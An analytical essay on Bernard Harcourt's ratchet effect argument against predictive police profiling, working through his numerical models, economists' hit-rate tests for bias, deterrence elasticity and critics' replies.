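# Bernard Harcourt's ratchet effect argument against predictive profiling

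## Profiling, prediction and the terms of the argument

In his ratchet effect argument, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt considers police who pay more attention to a group because they expect its members to offend more often. He argues that the group's share of the people arrested and imprisoned will then rise above its share of offenders. If police treat those arrests as evidence of where the offenders are, they will search the group more heavily the next year, and the gap will widen.

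Harcourt set out the argument near the end of *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003), a history of statistical prediction in American criminal law. In 2000, African Americans made up about 13% of the United States population and 46.3% of state and federal prisoners, and he asked whether the growing use of prediction had helped to produce that imbalance. He applied the argument to police searches of cars in *Rethinking Racial Profiling* (2004), when more than four hundred law enforcement agencies were collecting new data on such searches. He states it most fully in chapter 5 of his book *Against Prediction* (2007).

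Harcourt argues against what he calls actuarial methods. In the 2003 article he borrowed the psychologist Paul Meehl's distinction between clinical prediction, which rests on an experienced person's judgement, and actuarial prediction, which combines facts mechanically to produce a probability. The book's definition, which Barnes (2008) quotes in her review, *Against Judgment*, is closer to police work. It covers decisions that rest on "statistical correlations between group traits and group criminal-offending rates". A parole board makes such a decision when it looks up the reoffending rate for a prisoner's type. An airport drug agent who works from a list of traits that past couriers had in common also fits the definition, though more loosely.

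Profiling, in this sense, means directing police attention at people partly because they belong to a group with a higher predicted rate of offending. Harcourt uses the term broadly. For him, a police department profiles by race if members of a racial group make up a larger share of its stops than of the population, even if no officer ever mentions race. He concedes that many commentators would not call this racial profiling. He also intends the argument to cover groups not defined by race, such as former prisoners, or wealthy people whom tax inspectors suspect of evasion.

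The ratchet effect is one of three criticisms in the book. Harcourt also argues that profiling can increase total crime, because the people whom police neglect may respond by offending more. His other criticism is that the habit of prediction has changed people's idea of just punishment, so that a sentence now depends mainly on the convict's record, read as a forecast of future crime. The ratchet criticism concerns the make-up of the carceral population, which includes everyone with a criminal justice contact such as arrest, conviction, probation, prison or parole. Barnes reads it as a reply to selective incapacitation, the policy of using scarce resources to lock up the people likely to commit the most crimes. One of these criticisms can hold even if another fails, because profiling can increase crime only if people react to how heavily police watch them, whereas the ratchet effect is strongest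 if they hardly react.

### The case for profiling

The argument for profiling that Harcourt answers combines a factual claim with a claim about fairness. The factual claim is that some groups commit a disproportionate share of certain crimes. As evidence for it, Harcourt cites the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, who attributed about 80% of the racial disproportion in American prisons in 1979, and about 76% in 1991, to differences in arrest rates. Heather Mac Donald made the same point against critics of the police in City Journal's *The Myth of Racial Profiling*, arguing that a high rate of minority stops may reflect a high rate of minority crime and so cannot by itself prove racism. The weakness of this evidence is that it uses arrests to measure offending. David Harris, a critic of profiling, objected that arrests measure what police do, and Harcourt's argument, if accepted, gives a further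 reason to distrust them.

The claim about fairness is that police should divide their effort according to each group's share of crime, regardless of its share of the population. If a group makes up 25% of residents and 45% of offenders, it should receive about 45% of police attention. Howard Safir, a former New York police commissioner, defended his department's stops by saying that their ethnic breakdown matched that of the people committing crimes in the city. Bernard Parks, chief of the Los Angeles police, was blunter. He said that Colombians were the main suspects in robberies of jewellery sellers, and that watching a car full of them outside the jewellery market was "common sense". Randall Kennedy, a law professor who opposes racial profiling, reported the remark in *Suspect Policy*, an article in The New Republic, and accepted that one can defend such selectivity on non-racist grounds.

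Advocates usually add that the practice is efficient, since officers who search where offending is common will catch more offenders per hour. But an efficient distribution of searches differs from a proportionate one. Suppose that 8% of one group and 6% of another carry drugs, that these rates never change, and that officers cannot tell carriers from anyone else. A department that wants as many finds as possible should then direct every search at the 8% group, not just a proportionate share. Economists who defend the efficiency of profiling therefore need to explain why police would ever search anyone else, and their explanation relies on how people respond to police searches.

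### The model of Knowles, Persico and Todd

The economists Knowles, Persico and Todd give the leading account in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001). They wanted to know whether police who search black motorists more often than white ones are prejudiced or simply trying to maximise arrests.

In the version that Knowles and colleagues circulated in August 1999, a motorist decides whether to carry drugs by weighing a gain *u* from getting them through against a loss *j* from being caught. If police search motorists of that type with probability γ, carrying is worth (1 − γ)*u* − γ*j* on average, and not carrying is worth nothing. The motorist is indifferent when γ = *u*/(*u* + *j*). Police gain one unit from each find, and each search costs them *t*. If the chance of finding drugs on some type of motorist is above *t*, they search every motorist of that type. Those motorists then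 stop carrying, and police no longer gain from searching them. In equilibrium, both sides must be indifferent, so police search each type just often enough that carrying is worth nothing on average, and a search of any type finds drugs with probability *t*.

Suppose every motorist loses 9 units if caught carrying drugs, while a successful trip gains members of one group 1 unit and members of another 3 units. Police will search 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, but the hit rate, the share of searches that find an offence, will be the same in both. Economists call this unequal treatment statistical discrimination, because it comes only from the wish to find drugs. Knowles and colleagues represent prejudice as a lower cost of searching one race. A prejudiced officer will keep searching black motorists even when those searches succeed less often, so a lower hit rate for black motorists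 is a sign of prejudice, and equal hit rates are a sign of its absence.

The test is attractive because it needs little data. An analyst can never recover everything an officer noticed at the roadside, such as a nervous driver or a missing trunk key. Under the model this does not matter, since hit rates should be equal whichever traits the analyst has on file. Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,590 searches by Maryland state police on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. About 63% of the motorists searched were black, compared with 18% of drivers on the road in an earlier survey. Police found drugs on 34% of the black motorists they searched and 32% of the white ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The figure for Hispanic motorists was 11%, which under the model would be evidence of prejudice.

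That result did not hold when Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, included the same police force's searches on all roads. Interstate 95 supplied about a third of these searches. Over the original period, the hit rate was 35% for white motorists, 29% for black motorists and 10% for Hispanic motorists. Sanga could reproduce the black–white equality only on Interstate 95, the road at issue in a lawsuit over racial profiling, and suggested that police may have changed their conduct there in response. Dharmapala and Ross, in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, took into account that police often never observe a potential offender, and found the Interstate 95 data compatible with both prejudice and its absence. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the test, again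 using Maryland data.

Harcourt objects more to what the economists have police maximise than to their statistics. As Harcourt (2006) describes their view in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, police may use race up to the point where hit rates (the share of searches that succeed) are equal, and its use becomes invidious only beyond that point. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the book in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, objects that a police department exists to reduce crime, and an officer can improve the success rate of searches without doing so. The economists had partly recognised this. In the December 1999 version of their paper, Knowles and colleagues reported that in some circumstances police might interdict drugs more efficiently if the law forced them to be colour-blind.

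### Offending rates, hit rates and elasticity

Much of the dispute is about what it means to say that one group "offends more". In his book's chapter on highway searches, Harcourt separates two meanings. The natural offending rate is the share of a group that offends when police search at random. The real offending rate is the share that offends under the policing actually in place. He admits that the natural rate is not wholly natural, since it may still depend on how much random searching police do. But it is the only fair basis for comparing groups, because profiling has not yet affected it.

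A group's real and natural offending rates differ to the extent that its offending responds to policing. Elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in the group's offending for a 1% change in how heavily police search it. For example, an elasticity of −0.5 means that 10% more searching reduces offending by 5%. If elasticity is zero, the two rates are identical, however uneven the policing.

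The table below starts from figures that Harcourt uses in the book and Diggit Magazine reproduces: a minority of 200,000 people with a natural offending rate of 8%, a majority with a rate of 6%, and 10,000 searches. The majority has 800,000 people. The shift in searches, the elasticity and the officers' skill are invented for illustration.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Natural offending rate | 8% | 6% |
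| Searches at random | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Searches under mild profiling | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| Real offending rate, elasticity 0 | 8% | 6% |
| Real offending rate, elasticity −0.5 | 7.6% | about 6.1% |
| Hit rate at elasticity −0.5, if officers pick people four times as likely as average to offend | about 30% | about 24% |

A group's offending share is the fraction of all offenders who belong to it. Under random searching, the minority accounts for 16,000 of 64,000 offenders, so its offending share is 25%. Random searches would also give it about 25% of arrests. This is the benchmark for the ratchet effect, a growing gap, caused by profiling, between a group's share of the carceral population and its offending share.

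As the last row shows, a hit rate can be several times the offending rate, because officers choose whom to search. In a 1982 government study that Harcourt describes, federal drug agents watched about 107,000 airline passengers, approached 146 of them, searched 96 and found contraband or other evidence of crime on 49. About half of the searches succeeded, but this does not mean that half of all the passengers were smuggling.

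These definitions also clear up an apparent contradiction in the economists' model. Once hit rates are equal, the two groups' real offending rates should be equal too, so an economist who justifies the extra searches by saying that one group offends more must mean that the group would offend more if police relaxed, which is a claim about its natural rate. Someone who thinks that offending does not respond to policing can mean either rate, since on that view they are the same. Harcourt thinks the economists also leave open whether one group offends more at every level of searching or only when searches are few, with the two groups' rates crossing as searches increase.

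It is hard to say which of these pictures is true of any actual highway. Published police records list searches and finds. They do not measure elasticity, and they cannot show natural offending rates unless police search at random, which they rarely do.

### The premise that Harcourt grants

Harcourt had evidence against the claim that minorities offend more. New York's attorney general had found that police stops of African Americans in the city led to arrest less often than stops of white people. In 1998 and early 1999, police made 9.5 stops of African Americans for every stop that led to an arrest, compared with 7.9 for white people. In the Street Crime Unit, the figures were 16.3 and 9.6.

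Harcourt sets this evidence aside. He supposes that the lower success rate is a by-product of extreme over-searching and assumes, for the sake of argument, that minorities do offend at the higher rate profilers allege. This concession separates his case from an older, simpler complaint. Harris had already called racial profiling a self-fulfilling prophecy, arguing that police find crime wherever they spend their time. A defender of profiling can reply that police spend their time there because that is where the crime is. Harcourt grants that reply and argues that the disparity will grow anyway. His conclusion therefore does not depend on showing that any officer is prejudiced or that the original estimate of who offends was wrong.

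## How the disparity grows when offending does not respond to policing

The argument needs four premises, and Harcourt lists three of them in the 2003 article. Police have limited resources, so an extra search of one group means one fewer of another. Crime is plentiful, so a year of arrests hardly reduces the number of offenders still to catch. Police also lack reliable measures of natural offending rates, so they depend on their own arrests, informants and intelligence. The remaining premise is an updating rule, by which police use one period's arrests to divide the next period's searches between groups. In Harcourt's version, a group that made up 60% of last year's arrests receives 60% of this year's searches. He adds in a footnote that his premises amount to assuming an extremely low elasticity of offending.

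These premises suit drug possession, which police discover mostly by searching people, better than robbery, which victims report and whose perpetrators they can describe. Howard Safir's defence of New York's stops relied on eyewitness identifications. A department that based its stops on these identifications would not be using Harcourt's updating rule, because a witness's description does not depend on whom police stopped last year. Harcourt expects the effect to be strongest for offences that mostly go unreported, such as drug possession, gun carrying and tax evasion.

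Some evidence suggests that police learn from their own arrests. Federal drug agents built the drug-courier profile partly from traits they had noticed among people they had caught, and the government told the Supreme Court that the profile "is constantly modified in light of experience". This evidence does not show that any police force divides its searches in proportion to past arrests, as the model requires.

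### The example in the book

The book's example is the city introduced earlier, where 8% of the minority and 6% of the majority offend. If police make their 10,000 searches at random, they catch 160 minority offenders and 480 majority offenders. The minority then makes up 25% of the 640 arrests, the same as its share of all offenders.

Harcourt then supposes that police profile. The number of finds rises to 680, and the minority's share of them to 47%, according to Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling*. These totals imply 4,000 searches of the minority, with 320 finds, and 6,000 of the majority, with 360. Police catch 6% more offenders overall, but twice as many from the minority and 120 fewer from the majority. An offender from the minority is now about 2.7 times as likely to be searched as one from the majority. This conflicts with Harcourt's ideal, which Peter Moskos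 quotes in a review for the *American Journal of Sociology*, that everyone who commits a crime "should have the same likelihood of being apprehended".

One year of profiling therefore produces a gap between the minority's share of arrests and its share of offending. The ratchet effect requires this gap to grow, which happens only if police also use the arrest figures to decide whom to search next. Suppose they treat the minority's 47% share of arrests as its share of offending and give it 47% of the next 10,000 searches. Its share of arrests rises to 54%, then to 61% and 68% over the next two rounds, although neither group has changed its behaviour.

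The general rule is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of minority arrests for each majority arrest. Let *s* be the minority's share of searches and *a* its share of arrests, and let *p* and *q* be the hit rates for the minority and the majority. Then

*a* / (1 − *a*) = (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (*p* / *q*)

Under the updating rule, this year's *a* becomes next year's *s*, so each round multiplies the odds by *p*/*q*. In the book's example that ratio is 8/6, or about 1.33. If the hit rates stay fixed and unequal, the minority's share of arrests approaches 100%. Starting from 47%, it reaches almost 90% after eight more rounds.

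The disparity grows because profiling counts the same difference in offending more than once. Under the fairness argument for profiling, a department that knew the true offending shares would give the minority 25% of searches, equal to its share of offending. That 25% already reflects the minority's higher rate of offending. Each search of a minority member is also more likely to succeed, so the higher rate counts again. As a result, the minority makes up 30.8% of arrests in the first year, more than its share of offending, even though the department has perfect information. In this model, arrests match offending shares only when police divide searches in proportion to population.

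If the two groups offend at the same rate, *p*/*q* is 1 and the odds stay the same. A department that starts by directing 40% of its searches at a fifth of the population will make 40% of its arrests there every year. It can't detect the mistake from its arrest figures, but using them won't make the mistake worse. Harcourt writes that the disproportion would also increase if all groups offended equally, but he assumes that police give the minority an ever larger share of their effort, which the updating rule would not make them do.

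When the minority's hit rate is lower, the rule shifts stops away from the minority. By the attorney general's figures for New York, stops of African Americans led to arrest about 0.83 times as often as stops of white people, so a department that faithfully followed its arrests would have moved its stops away from African Americans. The growth in disparity therefore depends on a premise that Harcourt grants to the defenders of profiling, that the minority offends more and that searches of it succeed more often.

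### The 2003 model and the incapacitation effect

Harcourt's 2003 article has a more elaborate example, loosely based on New York. A city of eight million has two million men aged 15 to 40, who commit all its crimes. A quarter of these men are from the minority. The city's prisons and jails hold 55,000 of the men, 45% of them from the minority. Harcourt measures offending by these prison figures, so he counts 4.95% of minority men and 2.02% of majority men as offenders.

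Police make 150,000 stops a year, and at first 45% of them are of minority men. In the first year they jail 3,341 minority men and 1,664 majority men, so the minority makes up 66.8% of new admissions. The share rises much faster than in the book's example because the hit rate for minority men is about 2.45 times the rate for majority men.

Harcourt then concedes more to the defenders of profiling by including an incapacitation effect, the fall in offending that comes from locking offenders up. He assumes that every extra prisoner means one fewer offender at large. He counts the extra prisoners by comparing each year's admissions with the 1,856 minority men and 2,269 majority men whom random stops would have sent to prison at the original offending rates. In the first year, profiling sends 1,485 more minority men and 605 fewer majority men to prison than random stops would have. He therefore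 subtracts 1,485 from the number of minority offenders, adds 605 to the number of majority offenders, and uses the new offending rates to calculate the next year's results.

The table's figures for the first five years are from Harcourt's article. Those for years six to eight extend the same calculation and are not in the article.

| Year | Minority share of new admissions | New admissions | Minority offending rate at year's end | Majority offending rate at year's end |
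|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 5,005 | 4.65% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 5,685 | 4.09% | 2.14% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 5,610 | 3.46% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 93.0% | 5,000 | 2.90% | 2.38% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 4,294 | 2.46% | 2.52% |
| 6 (extended) | 94.1% | 3,696 | 2.14% | 2.65% |
| 7 (extended) | 92.8% | 3,251 | 1.90% | 2.79% |
| 8 (extended) | 89.7% | 2,953 | 1.75% | 2.92% |

Harcourt concludes from his five years of figures that new admissions become more and more skewed, which is true of those years. He also concludes that stops become more efficient, with police jailing more people each year from the same number of stops. But in his own totals, admissions peak in the second year and by the fifth are only 169 above the 4,125 he expects from random stops. The second conclusion would be correct if imprisonment had no effect on offending. Admissions would then climb to about 7,280 in year five, and the minority's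 share of them to 98.6%.

His tables also stop just before the trend reverses. By the end of year five the minority offends slightly less than the majority, so *p*/*q* falls below 1 and the updating rule begins to push the minority's share of admissions down. In year six, police following the rule catch slightly fewer offenders than they would by stopping men at random. By year twelve the minority's share is about 42%, below its starting level of 45%.

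The disparity remains in year eight, when the minority makes up about 90% of admissions but only 19% of offenders at the start of the year. In year five the figures were 94% and 29%, so the gap between the two shares, which defines the ratchet effect, has grown even though the share of admissions has fallen. The admissions figures cover only men jailed after stops. If profiling is the only thing that changes the prison population, as Harcourt assumes, the minority's share of all prisoners rises from 45% to about 62% over the five years. That is a large increase, but the 94% figure exaggerates the effect on the prison population as a whole.

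The reversal happens because the incapacitation effect in these tables is too strong to fit the premise that crime is plentiful. The first year's admissions equal 9% of all the offenders in the model, and the number of minority offenders halves in five years, whereas profiling in the book's example catches 680 of 64,000 offenders, or about 1%. Harcourt's subtraction is also cumulative, so none of the extra prisoners is released during the period. He also assumes that nobody replaces an imprisoned offender, but Moskos points out that a wholesale drug supplier who loses couriers will send more. Each of these assumptions makes incapacitation look stronger than it is likely to be for drug offences. If it were weaker, the minority's share would keep rising for longer. Harcourt concludes that the ratchet effect will probably outweigh incapacitation where crime is plentiful. This is reasonable,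 but it follows from the fixed-rate arithmetic, whereas in his tables the police are running out of offenders to catch.

Incapacitation also raises the question of what is wrong with a skewed prison population. Sapir (2008), in *Against Prevention*, notes that the ratchet argument assumes that prediction works. He asks why courts that can tell who is likely to reoffend should not lock those people up for longer. Sapir, an Israeli public defender, does object to this, because it makes people suffer for their traits rather than for wrongs they have done, but his objection would stand even if the prison population were proportionate. According to Sapir, Harcourt answers that the ratchet effect is a harm to be weighed against benefits, so he can accept prediction for the most heinous crimes, where more is at stake.

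### Objections to the updating rule

Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, argues that the police in Harcourt's model make an obvious logical mistake. If offending is fixed and the police know which group offends more, they should search only that group from the start instead of shifting their searches towards it gradually.

Margalioth's criticism of the model is sound. In the book's example, police who spent all 10,000 searches on the minority would find 800 offenders, against 680 under the milder profile. But this would produce a worse disparity than Harcourt's model does, since the minority would make up 100% of arrests in the first year. The minority's share would reach its limit immediately instead of growing gradually, so the objection does not resolve concerns about who ends up in prison.

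The behaviour of the police in Harcourt's model is easier to understand if they are trying to be proportionate. Officials who defended profiling claimed to match their stops to each group's share of crime, and none of them proposed stopping only the profiled group. A department that had this aim but only arrest figures to guide it would shift its searches gradually, because each year's figures would seem to justify searching the profiled group slightly more. Officers also have a motive to go where arrests are easy. The criminologist Michael Tonry, whom Harcourt quotes, describes an officer who could make two drug arrests a month in Highland Park, a Chicago suburb, or six in Woodlawn, a Chicago neighbourhood, and whose superiors measure productivity by arrests. This motive would favour a faster shift than in Harcourt's model.

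A department could instead fix the minority's share of searches and ignore later arrests. Harcourt responds by asking which year's figures the department should use. The black share was 23.1% in 1926, 45.8% in 1982 and 51.8% in 1991, and he sees no reason to regard any of these as the natural one. This is a good argument against treating a past arrest or prison figure as a true measure of offending. But it does not defend the ratchet effect against this reply, because any fixed share, even a badly chosen one, would stop the disparity from growing. With 45% of stops going to minority men and no incapacitation, the 2003 model would produce 66.8% minority admissions every year, a permanent but stable disparity.

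This matters because Harcourt says the ratchet effect follows logically from profiling, unlike the deterrent response (the change in offending when people react to more or less policing). When offending rates are fixed, profiling necessarily creates a gap between a group's share of arrests and its share of offending. But the gap grows only if police also keep interpreting their arrests as if they had searched at random.

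Barnes's main objection is that the ratchet effect depends on "slavish reliance on biased data". She argues that police could weaken it by admitting that their sample is skewed, or cure it by drawing an unbiased one. In Harcourt's simple examples, they could avoid the need for a new sample by dividing finds by searches. In the book's example, 320 finds in 4,000 searches is 8%, and 360 in 6,000 is 6%, which are the natural offending rates that police supposedly cannot know. A department that recorded its unsuccessful searches would see that the minority's larger share of arrests came partly from the extra searching.

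Real police records are harder to correct in this way, because officers choose whom to search and may choose more carefully in one group than in another. Harcourt accepts only random searches as a measure of natural offending rates. He and Barnes therefore agree that police lack a reliable measure of these rates, but disagree about whether having one would make profiling acceptable.

Harcourt answered several of his critics in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2008), where, according to Barnes, he acknowledges that the ratchet effect is inconsistent with rational behaviour. Rational offenders would offend less once police searched them more, and rational police would then search them less. On her account, Harcourt accepts that his argument is about police who misuse statistics. How much the argument matters depends on how common such police are, which none of these authors measures.

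### Random searching as a remedy

Harcourt's remedy, set out in a three-page final chapter, is for police to choose whom to search by random sampling and for courts and parole boards to stop using forecasts of future dangerousness. In the book's example, random searching would bring the minority's share of arrests back to 25%, but police would make 40 fewer finds a year than with the milder profile and 160 fewer than if they searched only the minority. It would also end the updating problem, because police would get an unbiased estimate of who is offending and would no longer use it to choose whom to search.

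Barnes, a statistician and lawyer, prefers to alternate profiling with random searches. Highway police would profile as usual on some days, and on others they would stop speeding drivers by the toss of a weighted coin and ask to search their cars. Almost everyone speeds, so nearly any driver could be selected, and Barnes reports that very few refuse a search, even when they are carrying drugs. Police could use the random searches to measure how much each group offends and base their next profile on those figures. Alternating the two methods would also show how drivers respond to changes in policing, which random searching alone could not. Barnes admits that refusals, and drivers who take care to obey every traffic law, would still bias the results.

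The random share could not be very small. A department would need about 2,500 random searches of each group to tell a rate of 8% from one of 6%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is half of the year's searches in the book's example, although the department could spread them over several years. Clean data would not remove the disparity. If police used their new estimates to give the minority a proportionate 25% of searches, its share of arrests would be 30.8% again. Barnes's scheme would stop the gap from growing but leave the gap that any profiling produces when offending does not respond to policing.

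Harcourt's proposal for random policing also raises practical doubts. Barnes notes that American law requires suspicion or consent before most searches, and random selection provides neither. Someone would still have to decide which roads to patrol and which crimes to treat as serious. Moskos finds random policing hard to picture outside airport security and traffic patrol, and does not see how it fits with the aim of reducing crime. He adds that it would serve little purpose for officers who patrol only minority neighbourhoods. Even if these officers chose people at random, everyone they stopped would still be from the minority. To change that, a department would have to randomise where it sends officers, which would mean sending some away from the places where residents most often call for help.

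## What changes when offending responds to policing

If people carry drugs less often when they expect more searches, then searching a group more heavily will lower both its offending and the hit rate for its members. The other group, now searched less, may offend more. Harcourt cites American tax inspectors, who in the mid-1990s picked out drywall contractors and car dealers for audits. He expects that those taxpayers evaded less, while accountants and bankers, who had less reason to fear an audit, cheated a little more.

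These responses limit the ratchet. Under the updating rule, the minority's share of searches grows only while its hit rate is higher, so the share stops changing once the hit rates are equal. Police in the model of Knowles, Persico and Todd reach the same point, but by looking for the most productive searches.

### Where the disparity stops growing

The city in the earlier example has a million people, a fifth of them from the minority, and police make 10,000 searches a year. The natural offending rate is 8% in the minority and 6% in the majority. Officers cannot tell who is offending within a group, so hit rates equal offending rates. This version assumes that doubling a group's searches cuts its offending by 2 percentage points and that the response is linear, so halving the searches adds 1 point. The size of the response is invented for illustration, so results calculated from it are not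 estimates for any real city.

If police begin with random searches and then apply the updating rule, the minority makes up 25% of arrests in the first year, 29% in the second, 32% in the third and 34% in the fourth. The growth slows because the hit rates are converging, and the share settles at 36%. By then police search the minority 1.8 times as heavily as they would at random, and the majority 0.8 times as heavily. Both groups offend at 6.4%, the city's average at the start, so total crime has not changed.

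The table shows this outcome and two others, varying only the minority's response. In all three, doubling the majority's searches would cut its offending by 2 points.

| Cut in minority offending if its searches double | Offending rate where the groups meet | Offenders in the city | Finds per year | Minority share of those caught | Minority share of offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random searching, for comparison | 8% and 6% | 64,000 | 640 | 25% | 25% |
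| 2 points | 6.4% | 64,000 | 640 | 36% | 20% |
| 1 point | 6.67% | about 66,700 | 667 | 47% | 20% |
| 3 points | 6.29% | about 62,900 | 629 | 31% | 20% |

In all three cases the disparity stops growing, but a large gap remains. Deterrence itself contributes to the gap, because the minority's share of offending drops from 25% to 20% while its share of arrests rises. Police are 2.25 times as likely to search an offender from the minority as one from the majority with a 2-point response, and 3.5 times as likely with a 1-point response. The ratchet effect has ended, since it is defined as a growing gap, but someone who objects to profiling because it punishes offenders unequally has just as much reason to object to a gap that has stopped growing.

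If offending responds weakly enough to policing, the minority's share of arrests would still approach 100%, as it does with fixed offending rates. This would happen if doubling the searches cut offending by less than 0.4 percentage points in each group, because the minority's hit rate would then stay higher even if police searched only the minority. When police search at random, a 0.4-point drop corresponds to an elasticity of −0.05 for the minority and about −0.07 for the majority. Deterrence must therefore be very weak for the runaway version of the argument to hold, but it doesn't have to be zero.

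### When profiling increases crime

Harcourt works out the equations for his claim about total crime in *Rethinking Racial Profiling* and restates the result in words in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*. If the profiled group's offending responds less to policing than everyone else's (a lower elasticity), profiling will probably increase crime in the long run, because offending will rise more among the people police now neglect than it falls among those they target. He also states the result in terms of offending rates, saying that crime rises whenever the two groups' rates meet above the average before profiling.

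The version stated in rates is exactly right. Once both groups offend at the same rate, that rate is the new average, so crime has risen if it is higher than the old average. The version stated in elasticities is only a rough guide, because crime depends on how many offences each extra search prevents, which is not quite what elasticity measures.

In the example, a response of 2 points means that each extra search deters two people. If the minority's response is only 1 point, moving a search from the majority to the minority deters one more person in the minority but stops deterring two in the majority. Police move about 2,700 searches before the hit rates are equal, so the city gains about 2,700 offenders.

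Elasticity measures a percentage change in offending, and the same percentage of a higher offending rate is more people. When police search at random, the number of people deterred by one more search is proportional to the group's elasticity multiplied by its offending rate. The first searches moved to the minority would therefore raise crime only if its elasticity were less than three-quarters of the majority's (6% divided by 8%). If doubling its searches cut minority offending by 2.3 points, its elasticity would be −0.29, against the majority's −0.33. Harcourt's condition, as he words it, would suggest that crime should rise, but it falls slightly, to 6.36%.

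The rule can also fail in the other direction if offending does not fall in a straight line as searches increase. Suppose both groups have an elasticity of −0.5 at every level of searching, so that each further search of a group deters fewer people than the one before. A little profiling then reduces the city's offending rate from 6.4% to about 6.38%. But police who follow their hit rates keep increasing the profiling until the two groups' rates meet at 6.45%. Crime is then slightly higher than under random searching, even though the groups are equally elastic.

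Harcourt overlooks this when he illustrates the economists' model. He starts with offending rates of 1.5 and 1 per 100 million, and has police search the profiled group more and everyone else less until both offend at 1.3. He writes that successful searches have increased and total offending has fallen. But total offending would fall only if the profiled group were more than 60% of the population, and his search figures imply that it is about 29%. With that share, offending rises from about 1.15 to 1.3 in an example he means to show profiling at its best, so his case against the economists is stronger here than he makes it.

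Successful searches also cannot rise while offending falls if the number of searches is fixed, officers are equally skilled at choosing whom to search in both groups, and hit rates have become equal. In the table, successful searches increase from 640 to 667 when offending rises and decrease to 629 when it falls. A department that judged profiling by the number of successful searches would therefore rate it highest when it had increased offending.

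Depending on how people respond to policing, unequal policing can reduce crime even when the groups are identical. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 people, half of whom would never offend and half of whom would offend unless certain to be caught. Police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught and 50 people offend. If they announce that they will check only the 50 brown-eyed people, all of those people obey the law, and only the 25 blue-eyed people inclined to offend do so. Crime halves, although eye colour has nothing to do with offending. The result depends on deterrence having a threshold, so that checking people half the time deters no one, and on people being unable to change groups.

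Harcourt doubts that offending stays within the profiled group. He notes that suicide attackers in Israel had been young religious men, but from 2002 they included women and teenage girls. Offenders may also switch to a different offence. The economist William Landes estimated that there were 41 to 67 fewer hijackings of planes leaving American airports after the United States introduced mandatory screening in 1973. Later research by Jon Cauley and Eric Im, which Harcourt cites, found a proportionally larger increase in other kinds of terrorist attack. These findings show that a fall in the targeted offence is a poor measure of whether a policy has reduced crime overall, but they don't show how a profiled group would respond, because screening covered every passenger.

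### The two-part case and Margalioth's reply

Harcourt (2009) summarised his case in *Henry Louis Gates, Jr., Racial Profiling, and the Review Committee*, written after police arrested Gates, a Harvard professor, at his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the targeted population responds less to policing than everyone else, profiling is likely to cause more crime. If nobody responds, profiling produces the ratchet effect, which he thinks probably also increases crime by damaging people's work, education and families.

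Neither part covers the case most favourable to profiling, in which the targeted group responds at least as strongly as others. With the 3-point response in the table, the city has about 1,100 fewer offenders and the minority's share of arrests stops at 31%. Harcourt can still object to the remaining gap, but he would have to weigh it against the reduction in crime. His two criticisms can also apply together. If the minority did not respond and the majority responded by 2 points, police who allocated searches according to past arrests would end up searching only the minority, both groups would offend at 8%, and crime would be a quarter higher than under random searching.

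Harcourt calls it "conservative" to assume that the targeted group responds less to policing. He had earlier defended this assumption by arguing that groups that offend at different rates may well react differently to police. Shalizi suggests that the targeted group might respond less because people with few legal ways to earn money have less to gain from giving up crime. But a group could also offend more because many of its members are close to undecided, and those people would be the easiest to deter. Without measurements, neither assumption can be called conservative. Barnes adds that Harcourt's model gives everyone in a group the same elasticity, when individuals probably vary.

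Margalioth replies in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. This must be true in one sense, because police who want to reduce crime and know how each group responds cannot do worse by having the option to treat groups differently. But proper profiling may mean searching the group that offends less. In the 1-point case, police could reduce the city's offending rate to 6.2% by directing every search at the majority. Margalioth's claim is therefore compatible with Harcourt's, because Harcourt criticises police who search the higher-offending group to make more finds.

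Which of the two claims matters more in practice depends on what police are trying to do. Stashko (2023), in *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?*, tested both aims against data from American cities and found that only maximising arrests fitted the data. This supports Harcourt's description of police motives and also the economists' test for prejudice, which relies on the same description. Dominitz and Knowles (2005), in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias*, had asked what hit rates could reveal if police were minimising crime instead. In the 3-point case, such police could reduce crime further by searching the minority beyond the point where hit rates are equal, and the resulting lower hit rate for the minority would look like prejudice.

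Margalioth also objects that the ratchet argument assumes zero deterrence. Under that assumption, profiling is perfectly efficient, because police catch more offenders and nobody offends more in response. The objection is nearly right about a disparity that grows without limit, but it is wrong about a lasting disparity, which appears in every row of the table where police profile, even though policing deters people in both groups.

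Harcourt maintains his position on efficiency, and Barnes reads him as treating the difficulty of measuring different groups' responses as insurmountable. In the counterterrorism paper, he turns that difficulty into an argument about the burden of proof. Since he finds no evidence that profiling prevents attacks, he sees no justification for giving up anyone's right to equal treatment to try it. This argument is better than the claim that profiling raises crime because it does not depend on a guess about which group responds more. But there is no better evidence that random searching reduces crime, so the argument will persuade only people who already think unequal treatment needs special justification.

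Moskos is surprised by Harcourt's faith in deterrence. He argues that the discussions of elasticity become "frustratingly irrelevant" without the assumption that citizens weigh the consequences of crime. He would rather have Harcourt argue that longer imprisonment probably makes people more likely to reoffend. The ratchet effect would then increase crime even if everyone ignored search rates. But that argument would require evidence about prisons, which a model of police searches cannot provide.

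### Evidence on how groups respond

Harcourt admits in the book that the data on highway searches include no measure of elasticity, so he relies on what he calls reasonable conjectures. To measure how a group's offending responds to policing, researchers need a change in policing that was not caused by a change in crime, and such changes are rare.

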